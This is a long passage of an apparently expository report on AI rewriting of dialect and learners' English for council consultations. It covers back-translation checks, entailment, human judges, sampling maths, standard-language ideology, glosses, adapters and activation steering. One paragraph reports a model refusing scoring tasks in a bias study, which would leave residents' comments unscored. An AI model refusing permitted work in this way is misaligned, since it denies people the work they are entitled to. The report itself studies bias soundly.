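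However, that score does not take the standard English version into account. Suppose the model turns "the 14 be late" into "The 14 is late". When it translates that sentence back into AAE, it may well write "the 14 be late", because "be" is one of the dialect's best-known features. The two AAE texts then match perfectly, although the standard version is wrong. This is more likely when the same model translates in both directions, since one mistaken rule (that AAE "be" just means "is") can produce both the wrong standard version and the matching AAE text. A different model is safer, but it may have learned the same rule from similar text.

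*M-GATE* (2026) cites Somers's 2005 warning that a faithful round-trip translation does not guarantee a faithful translation in the middle. It also cites a 2010 study in which the two did correlate.

More recently, Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted errors, one per passage, in farm machinery manuals translated into 24 languages, and had a small model translate the passages back into English. After the model was trained on the manufacturer's other manuals, its back-translations hid many errors that they had previously shown, even though its scores for translation quality rose. The errors it hid most often were those that had weakened "must" to "should" or "may". The model had probably learned the usual wording of such manuals and wrote that instead of translating the errors. A back-translator trained on past consultations might likewise turn an unusual comment into a familiar complaint.

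*MAS-Bai* (2026), a study of machine translation for Bai, a minority language in China, also provides evidence for back-translation. Two bilingual researchers rated 150 draft translations for accuracy. A score based on translating the drafts back had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their ratings, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The system also used the back-translation scores to improve its translations, and about nine tenths of the improvement remained when the back-translator learned from separate examples. But the translations were generally poor, and picking out a bad draft among poor ones is easier than finding one misread "been" in otherwise good English.

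Oksanen also describes earlier work in which round-trip scores matched people's ratings well for whole translation systems but only weakly for single sentences. A council could therefore use back-translation to choose between two rewriters, but shouldn't use it to approve individual comments.

A second automatic check of REAL-AAE did include the standard English versions. A small sentiment classifier gave a tweet and its standard version the same label 81.4% of the time. It labelled 3,392 of the original tweets as positive, but 4,440 of the standard versions. Either the translations made some tweets sound happier or the classifier mislabelled some of the AAE, and the BERTScore of 0.95 doesn't show which.

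The simplest check on the corpus was to count failed translations. Of 17,495 attempts, the translator's safety filter blocked ten, mostly for sexual content or violent insults, and one came back empty. The model added its own explanation to five more. A council should count these failures too, because a blocked complaint about harassment at a bus stop could otherwise disappear from the consultation.

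### Comparing the two versions directly

One text entails another if anybody who accepts the first must also accept the second. A model can test for entailment in both directions. If the original doesn't entail the rewrite, the rewriter has added something, such as "has no other safe way to get home". If the rewrite doesn't entail the original, the rewriter has left something out, as when "I do night shifts, there is no bus at five" becomes "There is no bus at five."

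Entailment applies to statements, so the program has to turn a request such as "put mo buses on" into "The writer wants more buses" before testing it. The model also has to interpret the dialect correctly. If it treats "be late" as meaning "is late", a rewrite with that mistake will pass the test in both directions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier work that found dialect bias in entailment tasks.

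Comparing the two versions claim by claim gives staff more to act on. A model lists the claims in each version and matches them. For the earlier comment about the mother who doesn't drive, the list should show that the heaviest rewrite added "because", the council and the route number. An officer could correct each of these without rejecting the whole rewrite. The list needs a separate line for tone, because "this damn route" and "this route" make the same claim.

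Oksanen's results support reading both versions together. When he trained the same small model to compare each translation with the English manual, it detected most of the planted errors, but it did poorly on units and on kinds of number change that were not in its training data. A simple rule caught the changed numbers and units, but also flagged harmless rewording. On real Finnish translations, most of the model's alarms were false, so people would still have to read what it flagged.

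Planting errors is also a good way for a council to test its own checker. Staff could take 100 rewrites that they know to be faithful, change "is usually" to "is" in some of them, and reverse or remove a point in others. The share of these errors that the checker catches shows how far staff can trust it when it flags nothing. *M-GATE* cites research in which models that judge text favoured their own output, so the checker should be a different model from the rewriter.

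### Judgement by speakers of the dialect

People who speak the dialect can catch an error that every program makes. For REAL-AAE, three native speakers of AAE judged 2,000 of the tweets. They saw each original with its standard version and back-translation, and rated the standard version "same meaning", "partly the same meaning" or "meaning changed". All three agreed on 91.3% of the tweets.

That figure measures how often all three judges gave the same answer, whether it was "same meaning" or "meaning changed". The paper doesn't report how many of the tweets kept their meaning. For 2,000 tweets, 91.3% is 1,826 unanimous answers. If 1,500 of those were "same meaning" and 326 were "meaning changed", the judges would have unanimously approved only 75% of the translations. The real split was probably more favourable, but a council would need to know it.

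Judges can also disagree a great deal. Wu and colleagues had four language technology researchers judge whether scientific claims kept their meaning after a model rewrote them under instructions not to change the facts. The researchers made 391 judgements on 282 claims and found the meaning unchanged in 81.8% of them. But one researcher reported a change in only 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. At those rates, they would report changes in 38 and 262 of 800 comments, respectively. Part of the difference may be because the four did not all judge the same claims.

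Two people judged 109 of the claims, and they agreed on 78.9% of them. Statisticians correct such a figure for agreement by luck:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected by chance) / (1 − expected by chance).

Fleiss' kappa, a common version of this correction, uses a high estimate of chance agreement when one answer dominates. Here the estimate is about 72%, which gives a corrected agreement of only 0.25. Gwet's AC1, designed for such cases, uses an estimate of about 28%, which gives 0.71. A council could thus report "fair" or "substantial" agreement from the same judgements, depending on the measure, so it should publish the raw counts as well.

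For REAL-AAE, AC1 was 0.86 for whether the translation preserved the meaning and 0.93 for whether it preserved the sentiment, although the judges were unanimous about as often on both questions. AC1's correction for chance agreement is larger when answers are more mixed, so the judges probably found changes in meaning more often than changes in sentiment.

Clearer instructions might reduce disagreement among judges. Wu and colleagues told undecided judges to ask whether any possible evidence would support one version but not the other. By this test, "approximately 20%" differs from "20%", but "arguably outperforms" means the same as "consistently outperforms". That may be reasonable for a scientific claim, where the facts matter most. In a consultation, the writer's confidence is part of the comment, so the instructions should tell judges to count a lost "maybe" as a change in meaning.

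The choice of judges also matters. The REAL-AAE judges belonged to the research team and came from the West Coast, the Northeast and the Mid-Atlantic, so none represented Southern AAE. Aepli and colleagues had speakers of the Bern and Zurich dialects rate only their own dialect. They also hid the human translation from the raters, because people who see one may compare the wording without thinking about the meaning. A council could adapt this by having judges write down what a comment means before they see the rewrite.

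Learners' English has no native speakers who could check a rewritten comment. Someone who shares the learner's first language may recognise why they phrased a sentence as they did, but often only the learner can say what they meant.

### Approval by the author

An online form could show the resident both versions before submission, with the question "Does this say what you meant?" The resident should be able to correct the rewrite or send only the original. Asking the resident is the only way to find out whether "the light been out" meant that it had been out for a long time, or whether they wanted the night bus to start or stop using a road.

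Asking participants to approve rewrites works best when they read standard English well, as many dialect speakers do. A learner of English may approve a rewrite because it sounds better than anything they could have written. Oksanen describes a pilot study in which users of machine translation trusted fluent but wrong output more than clumsy output. Translating the rewrite into the learner's first language would only partly help. He cites a study of 52 users in which seeing a back-translation made people more confident in their translations without making the translations better. In another study, it helped English speakers judge more accurately whether a Spanish translation was fit to share.

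Residents may also approve additions because they like them. The man who wrote about the night bus might accept "has no other safe way to get home" because it makes his case stronger. It then becomes his own claim, but he has had help with his argument that a neighbour writing in standard English did not. Highlighting each addition and asking whether it is true would make him less likely to accept it out of politeness or haste.

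### How many comments to read

Suppose 640 of the 8,000 comments (8%) are in dialect. A random sample of 300 will contain about 24 of them. If speakers of the dialect find no errors in the sample, the council may want to announce that its rewriter is almost always right.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n comments is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is

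p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 comments, this 95% upper limit is about 1%. For the 24 dialect comments, it is 11.7%, or about 75 of the 640. The council could truthfully say that the rewriter had probably distorted no more than 1% of all comments, even if it had distorted about one in nine dialect comments.

The estimated error rate is also imprecise when judges do find errors in such a small group. With three errors in 24 comments, the estimate is 12.5%, but the 95% range runs from about 3% to 32%. These calculations also assume that the judges notice every error. If they notice only half, and find none in 24 comments, the upper limit is about 23%.

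The council would learn much more by reading the same number of comments in a different mix. If it read 150 dialect comments and 150 others and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 2% for each group. If learners' comments form a third group, reading 100 from each would give limits of about 3%. To get an overall rate, the council then has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all comments. Six errors in 150 dialect comments and one in 150 others would mean an overall rate of about 0.9%, because only 8% of all comments are in dialect. Dividing seven errors by 300 would give 2.3%, which is too high.

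Sampling by group requires finding the comments written in dialect, which programs do poorly. The comments a detector finds are probably those with the most obvious dialect, so the rate of rewriting errors among them may not apply to the rest. Speakers of the dialect should also check the sample of other comments for dialect the detector missed.

The council should report what kinds of error it found in each group, because an error rate counts them all equally. "Six errors in 150 dialect comments" is less useful than "three lost a habitual meaning, two reversed a negative and one gained an invented reason". A reversed negative can make a supporter look like an opponent, so two of those may matter more than a dozen slightly altered adjectives.

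Knowing the type of error also lets staff correct rewrites outside the sample, provided that each one is linked to its original comment. If the three habitual errors all came from changing "be" to "is", staff can search the original comments for that use of "be", correct the other rewrites and run the downstream model on them again. They could not do this from the rewrites alone, because "The 14 is late" could have come from either "the 14 late" or "the 14 be late".

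## The objection that standard English should not be the condition of being heard

Some people would object to rewriting "the 14 be late" as "The 14 is usually late" even if the resident agreed that this was what she meant and the downstream model gave her comment three out of five, the same as her neighbour's.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* raises this objection when it says that translation "erases the dialect rather than mitigating bias against it". The paper doesn't test the claim. An experiment could show whether rewriting makes the scores fairer, but not whether fairer scores are enough when the model is as biased as before.

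Klisura and colleagues, who built the system that the paper criticises, concede in their ethics statement that translation may "reinforce dominant linguistic norms at the expense of dialectal authenticity". They say systems should be transparent about how they adapt dialect and should give users some control. However, their own system has no step in which the user sees or approves the translation.

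### The belief that one variety is correct

Standard-language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is inherently correct and the others are defective versions of it. In *The Ideology of the Standard Language*, Milroy (2007) compares standardising a language with standardising electrical plugs. Both mean choosing one form and rejecting the rest, and any form would do. Standard English could have used "I seen it" instead of "I saw it", or "sope" instead of "soap", both of which Samuel Johnson's dictionary accepted as spellings.

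Most people who grow up with a standard language don't see these choices as arbitrary. They think "I seen it" is simply wrong and anyone who says it should have learned better. Milroy argues that this makes a kind of discrimination respectable. An employer who could not openly reject an applicant for her class or ethnic group can still reject her for her grammar. People who use non-standard forms often belong to minority ethnic groups or lower social classes, so rejecting applicants for their grammar often excludes the same people.

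In a 1997 book that Dumrukcic quotes, the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green defined the ideology as "a bias toward an abstract, idealized homogeneous language" that dominant institutions impose and maintain. A council that rewrote every comment in standard English could be one of those institutions, whatever its staff believed about grammar.

But people can use a standard without accepting the ideology. Milroy himself considers standard varieties useful, because far more people understand them than understand any local dialect. A council can publish its notices in standard English for that reason and still regard AAE as equally correct. The dispute is whether it can also rewrite residents' comments without treating their English as inferior.

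### Readers who find fault anyway

Jonathan Rosa and Nelson Flores argue in *Unsettling Race and Language* (2017) that the problem lies with listeners, who hear racialised speakers (people whom others sort and judge by race) as deficient even when those speakers use language that would sound normal from a white speaker. If so, rewriting people's words in standard English won't get them a fair hearing.

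*Language subordination*, a textbook chapter, provides some support. It cites studies in which identical schoolwork got lower grades when the name on it suggested the child belonged to a minority. It also describes a 2003 study in which Lindemann paired native English speakers with Korean students. Communication always succeeded when the native speaker had a neutral or positive attitude toward the Korean speaker's English. When the attitude was negative, a third of the attempts failed, and the participants rated even the successful ones as failures.

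Formal English can itself arouse suspicion. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) describes how Nigerians and others responded in 2024 when the investor Paul Graham wrote that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. They replied that they had learned such words at school, and one recalled that schools had flogged many of them for using their own languages. A rewriter could similarly make a resident's comment so formal that an officer doubts she wrote it.

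Rosa and Flores's argument applies less well to a model scoring an anonymous comment. Hofmann and colleagues measured prejudice against the dialect itself, without any mention of race, so changing the grammar could well remove the penalty. Rewriting would help a resident less if she signs her name, or if she speaks at a public meeting after officers have read the rewritten version of her comment.

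### The argument in premises

The objection to faithful rewriting has four premises:

1. When a model misreads or marks down a dialect comment, the fault lies in the model.
2. Normalisation leaves the model as it is and alters the speaker's words instead.
3. Altering the words treats the dialect as the defect.
4. Once rewriting hides the model's errors, there is less pressure to repair it.

Objectors conclude that a council shouldn't normalise comments even if nothing gets lost. The claim that rewriting treats dialect as a defect is about what rewriting implies about the speaker, and the claim about pressure predicts its effects. Either would count against normalisation on its own, so a defender has to answer both.

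The claim that the model is at fault is convincing for dialect. AAE speakers understand "the 14 be late", so a model that misreads it has failed at its task, and one that understands it but marks it down has treated the resident unfairly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also found signs that models treat standard English as the norm. When the researchers gave six models the start of an AAE tweet and two ways of continuing it, most preferred the standard English continuation. Phi-4, for example, chose it 59.9% of the time.

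The claim is weaker for learners' comments. When one man wrote "stop the night bus in my road", a council officer couldn't tell either whether he wanted the bus or wanted it gone. When a comment is ambiguous, the model is at fault only if it picks one reading without flagging the ambiguity.

### A working copy that asks nothing of the speaker

Defenders can reply that the software requires standard English but residents don't have to write it, because normalisation changes only a copy of their comments. The council keeps and quotes each comment as the resident wrote it, and uses the standard version only so that a program can file the comment under the right theme. They can add that software already converts every comment, standard or not, into tokens and then into numbers, and that people don't object to this.

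*Language subordination* uses the term "communicative burden" for the effort that both sides of a conversation must make to understand each other. Speakers of a standard variety often refuse their share and leave the other person to do all the work. Defenders of rewriting can also argue that a council that pays for a rewriter takes on at least some of that work.

This defence is persuasive as long as only the software uses the rewritten copy. It fails once officers read the rewritten comments or the summary quotes them, because the standard version then replaces the resident's own words. Officers who only see dialect after it has been rewritten also get no practice reading it, which will matter when the same resident emails them.

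In *Sound Reasoning* (2019), Yael Peled and Matteo Bonotti argue that bias against accents harms democracy by undermining equality between citizens. Two people with the same right to speak don't have an equal say if listeners discount what one of them says because of her accent. Readers can discount a written comment because of its dialect in the same way.

Their argument can support either side. If a resident's comment loses a mark for its grammar, she doesn't have an equal say in this consultation, which is a reason to rewrite it. But if her comment gets its full mark only after a program has removed her dialect, her equal say depends on standard English, which her neighbour already uses without noticing. That condition is easier to accept if the resident doesn't have to meet it herself and the councillors still receive her original words.

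### The comparison with interpreters

Councils already translate letters from residents who write in Polish, and this isn't usually seen as an insult to Polish. If they left the letters untranslated out of respect for the language, councillors who can't read it wouldn't know what the residents think. Defenders of normalisation can make the same argument about dialect. The Jamaican Creole speaker whose "drap a groun" became "drop the gun" needed an interpreter, and he was harmed because people assumed they could understand him without one. Translating a dialect can therefore be a way of acknowledging that it has rules an outsider may not know.

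This is a strong reply to the claim that rewriting treats dialect as a defect, but it depends on how the council does the rewriting. Few people regard Polish as bad English, but many regard AAE that way and may take a rewrite as a correction. Such prejudice can extend to denying that people have a language at all. Milroy quotes a school inspector who wrote in 1925 that London children "can make noises, but they cannot speak."

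Good interpreters also know both languages well, whereas language models have been trained on little AAE. Interpreters usually work in both directions, but a rewriter only turns dialect into standard English. A council that wants to rely on the comparison with interpreters should tell the rewriter to translate rather than correct, and have speakers of the dialect check the results.

The claim about defects is weaker for people who are still learning English. Someone who writes "she want" because he hasn't yet mastered the verb may welcome the correction, as long as the rewriter hasn't misread his meaning.

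### Fair results now and pressure for later

Nobody seems to have tested the prediction that normalisation reduces the pressure to repair models, but it is plausible. If the rewritten comments get fair scores, the council has little reason to complain to the company that supplies the model. The bias would still harm people whose writing the same model processes without rewriting it first, such as job applicants.

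A council can still complain about the model while rewriting comments. It could also run a sample of the original comments through the model and publish the difference in results. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026), a paper on language models and non-standard varieties, suggests that policy could require reports of the dialect gap. Such a rule would keep the model's fault visible while rewriting protected residents from it.

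Defenders also argue that residents who write in AAE can't wait for a better model. If the council will vote on the bus cuts in March, these residents need a fair result by then. A better model two years later won't bring back the 14 bus. Leaving their comments at a disadvantage to keep pressure on a software company would harm them for the sake of a fix that mostly benefits other people.

People who raise this objection cannot fully answer the argument from urgency. But urgency justifies rewriting only if it works, and only until the council has something better. In Klisura and colleagues' test, a single rewriting pass without notes on the dialect did worse than no rewriting. A council that adopts rewriting as a stopgap should set a date for reviewing it, because otherwise it will probably continue out of habit.

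### Access to the standard

The educator Lisa Delpit made the best-known case for giving people access to the dominant form of a language. In *The Silenced Dialogue* (1988), she argued that society has a culture of power with its own codes, including ways of speaking and writing, and that people who have power are often the least aware of them. In her view, well-meaning teachers who avoided teaching these codes directly left Black and poor children without them. She wanted schools to teach the codes openly, while valuing the language children brought from home and explaining that the codes were arbitrary.

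Her argument is uncomfortable for opponents of normalisation. A researcher who writes fluent standard English loses nothing by refusing on principle to translate a resident's comment, but the resident may get a lower mark and perhaps lose her bus service.

But Delpit wanted people to learn the code themselves. A hidden rewriter gives the resident the benefit of standard English in one comment, but leaves her no better able to write to her landlord. *The communicative burden in education* similarly calls for "mastery of new forms, not assimilation". Showing the resident both versions before she submits her comment would come closer to Delpit's proposal, because the resident could learn from the comparison and choose which to send. Rosa and Flores's work gives reason to doubt that even mastering the code would be enough, because a prejudiced listener can still find fault.

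### Whose standard

A council that rewrites comments still has to choose a standard, and people in some occupations have had much more influence over standards than others. According to Milroy, a standard variety comes largely from people who make their living by communicating widely, such as lawyers, journalists and business people. Dictionaries then record it as the usage of the educated. *Standard Language Myth* (2019) examines a 1993 Merriam-Webster dictionary whose editors said they included every variant that educated speakers use. Few words in it have three or more pronunciations, so the editors must have counted rather few people as educated.

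With a language model, the standard is usually American. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) counted how often the forms in 1,813 pairs of American and British variants appeared in public training data. American forms outnumbered British ones in all six initial training collections and all 21 datasets for later training. In those later datasets, they made up 76% of nearly 29 million occurrences. This could influence what models write, though it isn't necessarily unfair, since the United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom.

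They also had ten models answer questions in about 50 words, first in "English" and then in British English. A program classed each answer as American or British by comparing how often its phrases appear in American and British books. The table gives the share of answers classed as American for four of the models.

| Model | Formal questions, "English" | Formal questions, British English | Informal questions, "English" | Informal questions, British English |
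|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

Asking for British English made a large difference to the first three models but hardly any to StableLM 2, a very small model from a British developer. StableLM 2 splits the tested words into the same tokens as GPT-4, so buying a model from a British company doesn't guarantee that it starts from British English.

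The percentages probably overstate what a British reader would notice, because an answer can resemble American books statistically without containing any obvious Americanism. The program also made mistakes, though it classified about 93% of a set of news passages correctly. The models are now old, and they were answering questions rather than rewriting somebody else's words. A rewriter told to keep the resident's vocabulary may drift less toward American English.

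Speakers of less widely published standard Englishes have more reason to worry. Ugwuanyi describes an experiment in which the linguist Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT-4 to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English. The model exaggerated the features of Nigerian English and drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, a separate variety that readers would not expect in an abstract. A Nigerian resident who writes to the council in formal Nigerian English is already using a standard English, but a rewriter might still "correct" it into a British or American one.

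### What dialect speakers say they want

Research on what dialect speakers want from language technology does not clearly support or oppose normalisation. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah and colleagues (2025) interviewed and observed 13 Black American users of AI writing tools. The participants valued the help with their writing, but the tools failed to recognise common names and expressions in AAE, and participants found the corrections hurtful. A hidden rewriter would spare people that experience, but it would prevent them from noticing the changes and objecting.

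*My LLM might mimic AAE but when should it?* (Sandoval et al., 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about when a language model should write in AAE. Respondents wanted to make that choice themselves. They tended to prefer standard English in formal settings and were more interested in AAE in informal ones. A consultation is fairly formal, so some of them might welcome a standard English version of their comments. But someone who wants a chatbot to reply in standard English may not want a council to rewrite their own words in it.

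*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke et al., 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. Respondents were more in favour of tools that accept dialect, especially spoken dialect, than of tools that produce it, though opinions differed between groups. Normalisation could help build tools that accept dialect. Somebody who asks a virtual assistant for a bus time in dialect may not care whether the software translates the question first, as long as the answer is right. The same speaker might care much more in a consultation, where their words are a contribution to a decision.

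The history of a dialect may also affect how its speakers feel about rewriting. Platzgummer and colleagues compare South Tyrolean German and Kurdish, whose varieties they speak themselves. About 300,000 people in northern Italy use South Tyrolean German every day, and its near absence from training data has little to do with political exclusion. More than 40 million people speak varieties of Kurdish, which governments have systematically suppressed. A South Tyrolean may be used to writing to officials in standard German, while a Kurdish speaker asked to use the state's standard language may be reminded of earlier demands to do so.

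Since opinions differ, the council could let each resident decide whether it may make a standard English copy of her comment. But that choice is free only if refusing doesn't put her at a disadvantage. If the model marks down the comments of everybody who refuses, residents will learn to agree, and standard English will again be the condition of being heard. The council would need to have somebody who understands the dialect read those comments, or find a way to make the model assess the original wording fairly.

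## Ways to reduce the bias without replacing the participant's words

A council can keep "the 14 be late" as the resident wrote it and still make a misreading less likely. It can collect more information with the comment, explain the comment to the downstream model, alter that model, or check its results. Most of the experiments involve altering the model, which is the part a council is least able to change.

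### Changes to the form

A council can use its form to ask for facts that a model tends to miss. Below the comment box, it might ask how often the problem happens and offer "once", "some weeks", "most days" and "every day". A resident who writes "the 14 be late" and ticks "most days" has told the council that the bus is regularly late, even if the model misreads "be". The council could also ask whether a broken light is still out, or whether a resident wants the night bus to start or stop using their road.

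The council can also use the answers to test the model without rewriting any comments. If the model repeatedly files comments from AAE speakers who ticked "most days" under "one-off complaints", but doesn't do so for their neighbours who ticked the same box, it is misreading the dialect.

Tick boxes only cover what the council thought to ask. No list of options would have included the hospital cleaner's fear of the guard, so the form still needs an open box, and a person or a model still has to read the comments. Extra questions also take time to answer, especially for people who find written English hard.

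While the resident is still on the page, the program could ask a narrower follow-up question, such as "About how often is the 14 late?" It should decide whom to ask based on what the comment leaves out, not on its dialect. A neighbour who writes "the 14 is late" hasn't said how often, whereas the AAE speaker has already said that it happens regularly. Questioning only the AAE speaker would give her extra work because of how she writes.

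Some residents would rather speak than write, and a recording keeps details that spelling loses. For example, a listener who knows AAE can hear whether the speaker stresses "been" in "the light been out". But the downstream model will usually receive a transcript, which omits the stress. Transcripts can also be wrong. Liu, Held and Yang (2023) note in *DADA* that language technology's difficulties with AAE extend to speech recognition, and the Philadelphia court reporters also misheard AAE. A voice message also reveals the speaker's accent to whoever listens. Voice input is safest when the council keeps the recording and has a speaker of the dialect check unclear passages.

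### A gloss beside the original

A gloss adds an explanation in standard English to a comment and keeps the participant's words. With a gloss, the comment about the broken light might read, "the light at my stop been out [AAE: has been out for a long time and still is, if the writer would stress 'been'; otherwise, has been out]". A gloss can give both meanings, while a rewriter has to choose one. It can also explain that "they come telling me" expresses indignation, without adding "had the nerve" to the resident's comment.

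Models sometimes write glosses without being asked. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* discarded five translations that contained an added explanation, one of which ended with a note that "ion" is an informal spelling of "I don't". A council might prefer a translation with such a note, because it identifies the word the model had to interpret and a speaker of the dialect can check it quickly.

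A wrong gloss can still mislead. If it explains "be late" as "is late now", the downstream model may become more confident in the misreading, and a busy officer may read only the gloss. But the resident's words are next to the gloss, so the mistake is easier to notice than in a rewrite.

Glosses address misreading of a dialect but not prejudice against it, because the model still receives the original wording. They work better for sorting comments by theme than for scoring how well people argue.

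### Naming the dialect in the prompt

A council could instead tell the model which dialect a comment is in, but the evidence on this is discouraging. Kondapally and colleagues had models rate paired tweets again, this time with each tweet labelled as AAE or standard English. The labels widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini when the models rated the two versions together, but had no clear overall effect when they rated each tweet alone. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* also measured bias when a prompt names a dialect, and found that it ran in the same direction across the German dialects tested.

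A label such as "This tweet is in AAE" doesn't explain what habitual "be" means. It may activate what the model learned about the grammar, but also the stereotypes it learned. A note that "be late" here means "regularly late" gives the useful information without naming a group. This seems better, though these experiments tested labels, not notes like this.

### Asking the model to be fair

Adding "ignore the dialect" to a prompt takes almost no effort. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) tested instructions like this in a small study from Turin, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*. They gave three models 15 pairs of sentences in AAE and standard English, with eight tasks such as choosing adjectives for the writer, picking a job for them or deciding whether to trust them with something important.

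The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with three alternatives. The first told the model to act as an unbiased linguistic analyst. The second told it to reason step by step about whether it was judging what the person said or how they said it. In the third, one model drafted an answer, another checked it for stereotypes and unsupported assumptions, and a third revised it. A separate language model then scored each answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table gives the average score for African American English (AAE) minus the average for standard English.

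| Model | Ordinary prompt | Unbiased analyst | Step by step | Draft, critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

Asking the models to reason step by step improved Claude's scores but made Llama more biased. With the ordinary prompt, Llama rated the writers of 11 standard sentences and 7 AAE sentences as trustworthy. With step-by-step reasoning, the numbers were 14 and 2. Claude's scores improved partly because it began refusing tasks with replies such as "Cannot complete as requested". Refusing to guess a stranger's job is sensible, but similar refusals would leave a council with unscored comments.

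Critique and revision gave the smallest gap in all three models, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Some of the pairs hardly differ in dialect. In one, the standard version is "Things ain't easy, but I'm doing what I can", and the AAE version only changes "doing" to "doin". The model used to score the answers for stereotypes may also be biased by those same stereotypes.

In a consultation, one model could score a comment and give its reason, and a second could check whether that reason depended on the writer's English. The second model would catch a reason such as "poorly expressed", but it would probably miss a score that the first model had lowered because of the dialect if the stated reason was "lacks detail". Klisura and colleagues used a similar check for misreadings, comparing answers with the original question.

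### Scoring comments one at a time

Kondapally and colleagues' main finding applies to how a council arranges its comments rather than how it words its prompt. When the models rated the AAE and standard versions of a tweet side by side, the gaps between the ratings grew by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3, and grew for most traits for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Other versions of Llama did not show the increase consistently.

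The researchers then tried to reduce the bias in Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it. Their method, counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, is based on the principle that a result should stay the same if only the dialect changes. They trained the model to give the AAE version of each tweet the same scores it had given the standard version on its own. When the model rated tweets singly, the gaps shrank for about half of the twelve traits and grew for others, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of which traits improved. When the model rated the two versions side by side, the paper reports that the gaps shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

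A council that wants the twenty best-argued comments could have a model score each comment in a separate request, then sort the scores. This would be safer than giving the model fifty comments at a time and asking it to pick the strongest, which invites the kind of comparison that widened the gaps. Many comments will tie on a five-point scale, and asking the model to rank the tied ones would bring that comparison back. The council could instead have people read the tied comments, or draw some at random.

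The effect may be weaker in a real consultation, because the paired tweets had the same meaning and differed mainly in form, whereas two residents' comments usually differ in content as well. Still, scoring comments separately takes little extra work. Models that rewrite comments may instead need to handle many at once, since Karpo and Chernodub's models overcorrected less when they received many sentences together.

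### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra layers that researchers insert into a finished model and train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Held, Ziems and Yang (2023), in *TADA*, trained adapters on 1,000 pairs of sentences, using the Multi-VALUE program to turn standard English into dialect. An adapter learns to reduce

distance = | embedding of the standard sentence − embedding of the dialect sentence |.

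A second network is trained to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, and the adapter is also trained to make that network misclassify them. This adversarial training raised the results for AAE by only 0.3 points.

The adapter raised the average score across seven language tasks in generated AAE from 74.7 to 77.5, compared with 83.5 for standard English. Most of the gain (about 2.2 of the 2.8 points) came from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On sentiment, the task closest to a consultation, the score fell from 92.1 to 91.9. Adapters for other dialects raised the average by 3.9 points for Singaporean English but by less than half a point for Indian and Nigerian English.

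The resident's comment stays as she wrote it, but the adapter does something like normalisation inside the model by teaching it to treat a dialect sentence like its standard English equivalent. If the training pairs match "the 14 be late" with "the 14 is late", the adapter will learn that mistake, and there will be no rewritten sentence for anybody to check.

Each of these adapters also works for only one dialect, so the council has to know which dialect a comment is in. Liu and colleagues avoided this requirement by training nearly 200 adapters, each for a single grammatical rule such as negative concord. Another layer learns how much weight to give each adapter for a particular sentence. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 83.95% to 85.50% for AAE and from 86.57% to 87.16% for standard English, so about one point of the gain was specific to AAE. Ordinary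 further training on a mixture of dialects did almost as well, averaging 85.30% across five dialects against 85.62% for the adapters.

Both studies used a small, now outdated model and program-generated dialect. They show that the approach can work, but the gains are modest.

### Further training on real varieties

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three newer open-weight models on about 20 million tokens of real speech and writing in 18 varieties of English, then trained them again to follow instructions. The table gives the models' scores on a set of language tasks in standard English and in generated AAE.

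| Model | Standard English, before and after | AAE, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 → 64.0 | 56.1 → 65.6 | 12.3 → −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 → 49.3 | 43.2 → 43.8 | 9.7 → 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 → 50.8 | 52.8 → 43.7 | 10.0 → 7.1 |

The gap narrowed in all three models, but only Qwen became much better at AAE. Gemma became worse at both varieties, and its gap narrowed because its performance fell more on standard English. A council that looked only at the gap would have mistaken this for progress.

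A council could also train a model on its own residents' comments, but it would probably have too few. Srivastava and Chiang trained BERT on sets of 264, 2,641 and 26,415 sentences, and it needed a lot of data to learn new words and meanings. Eight hundred short comments in dialect would fall towards the lower end of that range.

### Activation steering

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* proposes using activation steering to change a model's behaviour while it runs, without training it. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. If the model treats African American English (AAE) and standard English differently, the activations should differ too. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations in three steps.

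1. **Find a direction.** The researchers put the openings of 7,000 tweets through the model in AAE and in standard English. At each layer, they subtracted the standard activation from the AAE one, averaged the differences and scaled the result to a length of one. This gave a direction, v, that points from standard English towards AAE.
2. **Choose the layers.** They used causal tracing, which damages part of a model's processing and then repairs it one place at a time to find out which places matter. In 1,200 sentences, they added random noise to the model's representation of AAE features such as "finna". They then restored the original activations layer by layer and measured how far each repair moved the model towards continuing AAE text in AAE. They kept the four layers with the largest effect.
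3. **Add the direction.** While the model runs, a program changes the activations at those four layers:

new activation = old activation + β × w × v.

The weight w is larger for layers that mattered more in the tracing, and β sets the overall strength. The researchers chose β for each model using 1,000 pairs of tweets and tested the result on another 2,000.

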